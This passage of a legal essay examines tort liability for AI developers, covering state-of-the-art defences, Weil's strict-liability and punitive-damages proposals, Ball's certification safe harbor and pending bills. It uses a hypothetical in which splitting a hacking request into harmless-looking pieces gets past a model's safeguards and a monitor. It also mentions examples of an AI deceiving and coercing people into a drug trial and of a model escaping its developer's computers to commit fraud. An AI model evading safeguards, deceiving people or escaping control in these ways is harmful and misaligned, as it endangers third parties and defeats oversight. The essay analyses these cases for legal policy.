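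These are allegations, and press reports up to 1 December 2026 mention no finding that ChatGPT is a product or that it is defective. The reported orders concern how the litigation is run. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs and told them to work together, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Four more suits followed on 14 October, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the group behind them expects these suits to join the proceeding. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible.

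A parallel federal suit has progressed no further on the merits. In April, Courthouse News reported, Judge Richard Seeborg declined to pause the case, which concerns a man who killed his mother and himself. His ruling addressed overlapping state and federal proceedings, not ChatGPT's design.

### What a developer's own reports prove

Asbestos plaintiffs had to reconstruct what their industry knew from old medical journals and company files, whereas AI developers publish dated accounts of the dangers they have found. A plaintiff can normally use a defendant's own statements against it, so a January test report describing how requests split into smaller parts got past the model's safeguards would be very strong evidence that the developer knew of that danger in March. The report would be much weaker evidence of whether a remedy existed, so it could defeat the defence to a warning claim without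 defeating the defence to a design claim.

The parties will often disagree about how specific the knowledge had to be. A sentence in a release report saying that criminals might misuse the model for cyberattacks shows that the developer foresaw the general risk, but not that anyone had thought of splitting a request into harmless pieces. The same problem arises in the suits over shootings. OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a claim over the 2025 attack at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The families suing over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, make the more specific allegation that the attacker's account had been flagged for "gun violence activity and planning", as Michigan Public (2026) reported. If they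 prove it, OpenAI will find it hard to claim that it did not know about the danger from that user, although the court would still have to decide whether it owed the victims a duty to call the police.

The state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October cite the company's own admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Bernard and Hendrix describe. An admission made after an injury proves what the company knew when it made the admission, but it helps to prove knowledge before the injury only if it reveals that staff had already seen the problem by then. Plaintiffs will therefore ask for the internal logs behind the admission.

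A clean test report helps the developer less than a damaging one helps the plaintiff, because the testers may simply have missed the danger. Under *Anderson*, a maker whose own tests contradict the findings of other scientists might reasonably decide not to warn, and so escape liability in negligence, but strict liability does not excuse that decision. If an outside laboratory had published the splitting trick in February, the developer could not defend a California warning claim by proving that its own testers had failed to reproduce it.

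### A safeguard published six months after release

Suppose the developer released its model on 1 March, a research paper first described both the splitting trick and a monitor against it on 1 September, and the attack on the hospital came on 20 September. Suppose also that the court treats the model as a product. This example leaves out the problem that a warning to the developer's customers might never have reached the hospital. The likely result depends on which rule the court follows.

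| Rule | Warning claim | Design claim |
|---|---|---|
| *Beshada* (New Jersey, 1982) | The developer cannot use the defence | The court left the question open |
| *Feldman* and the 1987 statute (New Jersey) | The developer wins if it proves that nobody could have known of the trick in March | The developer wins if no practical monitor was feasible in March |
| *Anderson* and *Kim* (California) | The hospital loses unless it proves that the trick was known or knowable in March | The developer probably wins if no monitor was feasible, but must prove that the model's benefits outweighed its risks |
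| Restatement (Third) | The hospital loses unless the risk was foreseeable in March | The hospital loses unless it shows that a reasonable monitor was available in March |

The publication date does not decide the design claim under any of these rules. If the September paper reported a real technical advance, the developer has a good defence. If the paper only combined tools that every developer already had, the hospital's expert could testify that a competent team would have built the same monitor in February. In Pennsylvania the developer could contest that testimony, but under *Sullivan* it probably could not cite its compliance with industry standards in reply.

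Suppose the developer's testers had discovered the trick in January and told nobody. The warning defence would then fail in every row of the table. The design defence may survive, but the hospital could argue that the developer should have delayed the release or withheld the model's hacking abilities. A jury might regard a less capable model as a reasonable alternative design.

Later updates could change these results by moving the relevant date. If the developer released a new version on 10 September, the hospital would argue that this was the product that injured it, and that the monitor was public by then. The developer would answer that nobody can build, test and deploy such a system in nine days. That answer would be much weaker if the attack had come the following March, after several more updates without a monitor.

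How the developer supplies the model also matters. Under New Jersey's statute, the relevant time is when a product leaves its maker's control, which is easy to identify for a scaffold or for a model whose files customers download. A model that runs on the developer's own servers arguably never leaves the developer's control. A court could treat each update, or even each use, as the relevant time, and either reading would shorten the period for which the developer could plead ignorance.

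Even without an update, the developer might have had to issue a warning once the paper appeared. *Feldman* and the New Jersey statute require warnings about dangers discovered after the sale, and the Restatement (Third) does so when the risk is substantial and the seller can identify and reach the people who need to know. A developer can message its business customers within hours, so it would struggle to show that warning them promptly was impractical, but finding every hospital that a stranger might attack would be much harder.

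Federal courts generally exclude evidence of a repair made after an injury when the plaintiff offers it to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The plaintiff can still use it to show that a safer design was feasible, if the maker disputes that. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's highest court refused to apply the state's version of this rule to strict liability. A jury in a California state court could therefore consider a monitor the developer added in October as evidence of a defect. The exclusion would not cover a July update in federal or California court, because the developer made it before the attack.

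## Should AI developers be liable even when they match the best current practice?

Gabriel Weil, a professor at Touro Law, thinks developers should be liable even when they match the best current practice, at least for the most capable models. Suppose the developer had used every safeguard known in March, including a monitor for split-up requests, and the intruder beat them all with an unforeseen trick. The hospital would probably lose a negligence suit and be left with its $13 million loss, because it could not identify a precaution that the developer had unreasonably left out.

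The full argument is in Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which the *Oregon Law Review* is due to publish in 2027 as *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Weil starts from the same problem that limits Epstein's defence of custom, which is that developers take too little care because strangers bear part of the risk. Negligence law corrects this only where the plaintiff can identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. According to Weil's summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, current law does not count a decision not to build or release the system as such a precaution.

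The developer therefore pays nothing for harm that occurs despite all known precautions, and has little reason to wait for better ones. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil said that a developer facing a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction should wait six months if better tools for understanding its model were on the way.

He also argues that negligence law gives firms no reason to invent new precautions, because it requires only established ones. That is slightly too strong, since under *The T.J. Hooper* a jury can require more than an industry customarily does. However, the precaution in that case was a radio, which was already on the market.

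### The test for abnormally dangerous activities

Weil's first remedy in *Your AI Breaks It?* is to extend an old form of strict liability for certain dangerous activities. Weil's examples are a neighbour who keeps a tiger and a firm that blasts with dynamite. The activity must be uncommon and must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. A judge, not a jury, decides whether an activity qualifies.

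Weil would apply the rule only to training and deploying advanced systems that developers cannot reliably predict or control. The first condition looks easy to meet, because few companies train such models, even if many people use them. The second is harder, because a developer would point out that its models had caused little physical harm so far. The plaintiff would respond by citing the industry's own warnings. For example, Ramakrishnan notes that OpenAI reported in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

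If a judge accepted the classification, the developer could not defend itself by citing industry custom or the state of the art, because the hospital would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. The hospital would still have to prove causation, which is harder because a criminal used the model to do the damage. Weil therefore also asks courts to take a broad view of which harms are foreseeable.

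### Punitive damages for a disaster that did not happen

Strict liability cannot make a developer pay for the largest losses. Nobody can sue after human extinction, and a $1 trillion judgment would bankrupt the defendant long before the victims collected it. Weil told AXRP that liability insurance tends to max out at around $10 billion. His second remedy is punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that the developer pays in advance for the disaster it risked.

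Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for one plaintiff's share, *S*:

*S* = *N* × (*CP* / *CT*) × (*EP* / *EA*)

*N* is the expected loss from disasters too large to compensate. *CP* is the plaintiff's own compensation, and *CT* is the total compensable harm that the developer should have expected to cause. *EP* measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of disaster. If they would halve both risks, *EP* is 1, but if they would halve the risk of injury and cut the risk of disaster by only a tenth, it is 0.2. *EA* is the average of that measure across all compensable harms. The last fraction makes the award larger for accidents that resemble such disasters.

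Suppose a release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an uncollectable $1 trillion loss, which makes *N* $100 million. It also carries a 1 in 100 chance of a smaller accident that would cost one hospital $13 million. *CT* is then $130,000, and *CP* divided by *CT* is 100. With only one kind of accident, *EP* equals *EA*. If the accident happens, the hospital receives its $13 million plus another $10 billion ($100 million × 100 × 1). A 1 in 100 chance of paying that $10 billion gives the developer an expected cost of $100 million, which equals the expected loss from the disaster. The $10 billion would be the same if the smaller accident cost the hospital more or less than $13 million.

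Weil's own example leaves out part of the formula. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), an AI system deceives and coerces 100 people into joining a risky drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The system also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, so Weil awards the group $2 billion in punitive damages. He does not divide this by the probability of the drug-trial accident, as the formula requires. If that probability was 1 in 100, the developer would have expected to pay only $20 million for a $2 billion risk. The omission may come from his suggestion that juries estimate *CT* from the harm a system actually did. In the hospital example, that would shrink the award from $10 billion to $100 million and remove most of the deterrence.

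The award could also be too large to insure if the smaller accident were rare. If its chance were 1 in 1,000, the award would be $100 billion, ten times what Weil thinks insurers will cover. He concedes that his scheme works badly when smaller accidents are unlikely to give warning of a disaster.

There are also serious legal obstacles. Courts currently award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far those damages may exceed compensation. In the hospital's case, the ratio would be about 770 to 1. There is no precedent for basing punitive damages on a disaster that never occurred. Weil believes state courts have the power to change their own rules but thinks legislation is more likely.

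A jury would also have to estimate *N*. Weil suggests using tests of whether a model could cause a given disaster and how likely it would be to do so. He accepts that the estimates would be rough, but says regulators need them too, and that errors matter little unless juries consistently estimate too high or too low. The jury would use the estimate a reasonable person would have made at the time with the information the developer had or should have had. The state of the art would therefore still affect punitive damages. A danger that no one could have discovered at the time would add nothing to them, although the developer would still owe compensation.

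His third remedy is compulsory insurance that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy the model unless it found an insurer to cover it at an affordable price or raised enough capital to cover itself. This would help with overconfident developers, because insurers would charge them for risks they had dismissed. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends a similar combination of strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for some uses and wider punitive damages.

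### Benefits to outsiders and misuse by outsiders

Ramakrishnan's 2026 article defends negligence against this kind of reform. Its main argument is that AI models benefit outsiders as well as harm them, so a developer that pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit may withhold a model that would make the public better off. Suppose a model would earn its developer $60 million, bring outsiders $100 million in benefits, and cause $80 million in expected harm despite all reasonable care. Society would gain $80 million from its release, but under strict liability the developer would lose $20 million and so withhold it. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care would not be liable for the harm and could release the model.

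Weil had answered a version of this argument in August 2024, in his reply to the Lawfare article by van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung. He wrote that governments should reward developers directly for benefits to others, through grants, tax credits or prizes, rather than give them a hidden subsidy by letting them impose risks on strangers. In the example, any subsidy above $20 million would make the release worthwhile. This works in theory, but an official would have to know which models deserved the money and how much, and Weil himself doubts that regulators can keep up with the technology.

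The problem is most acute with misuse, because the same ability can serve attackers and defenders. A model that finds weaknesses in hospital networks helps both intruders and the staff who repair those weaknesses. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the attacks without crediting it for those its model prevented. Ramakrishnan warns that liability could suppress access to such defensive tools. The case for strict liability is therefore stronger when a model does something harmful that nobody asked for, as in Weil's drug trial, than when a criminal misuses an ability that many others use well.

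Ramakrishnan proposes changing how negligence law treats harmful behaviour by the model itself. If a plaintiff shows that a model clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a child to commit suicide, the jury could find the developer careless without further evidence. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care. Under either version, the developer could still cite industry custom, but it would be less likely to win before trial by arguing that the plaintiff had not identified a missing safeguard.

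The hospital could use this doctrine only if writing the attack program in harmless-looking pieces counted as a malfunction. One of Ramakrishnan's possible tests is whether a human who did the same thing would have committed a crime, and a programmer fooled in the same way probably would not have. Another is whether the model acted against its developer's specific intentions, and the hospital might meet that test if the developer had trained the model to refuse such work.

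The malfunction doctrine makes carelessness easier to prove, but it does not make careful developers liable. Weil's proposal for strict liability would, and he thinks it would also spare courts from deciding what counts as reasonable care in a highly technical field. That advantage is smaller if a jury has to assign a dollar value to human extinction.

The two sides also disagreed in 2024 about the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires nuclear operators to carry insurance but caps their liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues saw it as a possible model for AI. Weil replied that engineers know how to make nuclear plants safe but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, and that developers should therefore bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

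### Does liability discourage developers from looking for danger?

Ramakrishnan's most troubling objection is that both negligence and strict liability give developers a reason not to investigate risks or publish what they find, because a test that reveals a danger also creates evidence for future plaintiffs. Yet the public depends heavily on developers to discover these risks. He concludes that changes to tort law cannot solve this problem, and that government bodies or neutral experts must have the power to check developers' work before anyone is hurt.

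In *Beshada*, the New Jersey court worried that a firm would gain from ignorance if it could plead the state of the art. Weil's strict liability removes much of that gain and gives the developer good reason to look for dangers, because it must compensate the hospital whether or not it knew of the danger. But the punitive damages he proposes bring some of the problem back, because an internal report that put the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000 could multiply the award by ten.

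Compulsory insurance is Weil's best answer here. A developer would have to disclose information to convince an insurer that its model was safe, although the insurer might keep that information private.

Experts surveyed by RAND also gave priority to disclosure. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), 24 US specialists assessed 11 categories of measures over three rounds in January and February 2025. They were most hopeful about incentives to find and disclose risks and about voluntary safety standards, and least hopeful about stricter measures such as mandatory audits and mandatory standards. Liability appears in neither group in the study's summary. The experts considered most of the 11 categories uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, so the study gives little support for building AI policy around lawsuits.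 The panel was also small, and it was surveyed before most of the current suits began.

Romanosky and colleagues suggest legal safe harbors for researchers. These would protect people who look for flaws in a model, not the company that a victim sues. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software vendor Emergent, says a presidential task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Limits on what agencies can do would not stop the hospital's lawsuit.

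### Protection in exchange for certification

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes nearly the opposite of Weil's reform. A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards. A developer that chose to join one, met its standards and underwent a yearly audit would be immune from tort claims over harm caused by users who misused its models. The plan adapts Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's idea of "regulatory markets", which *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses alongside registration schemes for models and AI agents.

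A developer would lose the protection by acting recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or by failing to comply with the standards. The protection would not cover breaches of other statutes, or a model that escaped from the developer's own computers and defrauded people. Ball also suggests weaker versions, such as one that removes the protection above $500 million in property damage, or one that presumes a certified developer took reasonable care but lets the plaintiff prove otherwise.

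Ball's reasons are mainly about misuse. He argues that fraud victims cannot sue the phone company, and that AI will be at least as basic to the economy as the telephone. He also argues that almost any misuse of a general intelligence is foreseeable in some sense, so foreseeability would hardly limit a developer's liability. He adds that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, and that a single bad ruling could set back the American industry in competing with China.

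The telephone comparison is only partly convincing. A phone company only carries the fraudster's words, whereas the developer's model wrote the attack program. The developer can also monitor requests in ways we would not want a phone company to monitor calls. Ball himself lists monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards only developers can provide.

Under the full version of the plan, the hospital would recover nothing from a certified developer that had been merely careless. The main objection is that certification could keep a weak custom in place. If the private bodies did not require a monitor for split-up requests, a developer could leave it out even after researchers had shown that it was cheap and effective. A jury could no longer find, as Hand's opinion allows, that the whole industry had lagged. Developers would also choose and presumably pay their certifiers, which would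 give them a reason to be lenient.

Ball anticipates the danger of a race to the bottom among certifiers. The commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose protection, so developers would have a reason to avoid lax certifiers. But the commission might hesitate to expose several major companies to lawsuits because of one company's failure, and Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument meant for serious misconduct. Revocation also depends on someone noticing that the standards are poor, which may happen only after an accident. The presumption of reasonable care seems a better compromise, because it would reward certification while letting the hospital show that the certified standard was out of date.

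A safe harbor could also weaken insurance. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that companies have no reason to insure against a harm if they do not expect to be liable for it. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel 2025) considers a third approach, a compensation scheme that pays victims quickly without deciding who was at fault. Such a scheme could cover the hospital's loss even if a safe harbor blocked its lawsuit, but it would need another way to make developers careful.

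### Bills that would change liability

Legislators have proposed changes in both directions. California has enacted a narrow one, AB 316, which stops defendants from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously but does not affect arguments about custom or the state of the art. Broader proposals have made less progress. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) describes a Rhode Island bill close to strict liability and a California bill close to Ball's plan. The Rhode Island bill would make even a careful developer liable to injured non-users if its system did something that would be negligence or intentional wrongdoing if a human did it.

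A bill from senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy addresses hacking by AI agents (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*), which Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes as draft legislation. The CLAIM Act is meant for plaintiffs like the hospital, who never dealt with the developer.

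Other federal drafts would limit the states. One comes from a bipartisan pair of House members, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Another, in the Senate, would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The Senate draft would also impose a duty of care. The commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

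| Proposal | Effect on developers' liability | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (US Senate) | More: a federal right to sue, based on product liability | Introduced in 2025 |
| Hawley–Murphy bill (US Senate) | More: civil and criminal liability for hacking incidents | Introduced by 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act (US House) | More: easier lawsuits by third parties | Draft, October 2026 |
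| S0358 (Rhode Island) | More: close to strict liability for harm to non-users | In committee, June 2025 |
| SB 813 (California) | Less: a shield for developers that meet third-party standards | Proposed, June 2025 |
| House framework draft | Unclear: no state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years | Draft, June 2026 |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Unclear: a new federal duty, but no state AI laws | Under negotiation, September 2026 |

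The effect of the last two drafts depends on whether they would displace ordinary tort law as well as statutes written for AI. Weil argues that any federal safety law should expressly preserve tort claims. Otherwise, a judge might decide that Congress meant to replace them. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) opposed an earlier plan for a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules for a similar reason, warning that it would leave a regulatory vacuum.

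Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends in January will lapse. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing new bills on testing, consumer protection and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*. Those bills will need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto.
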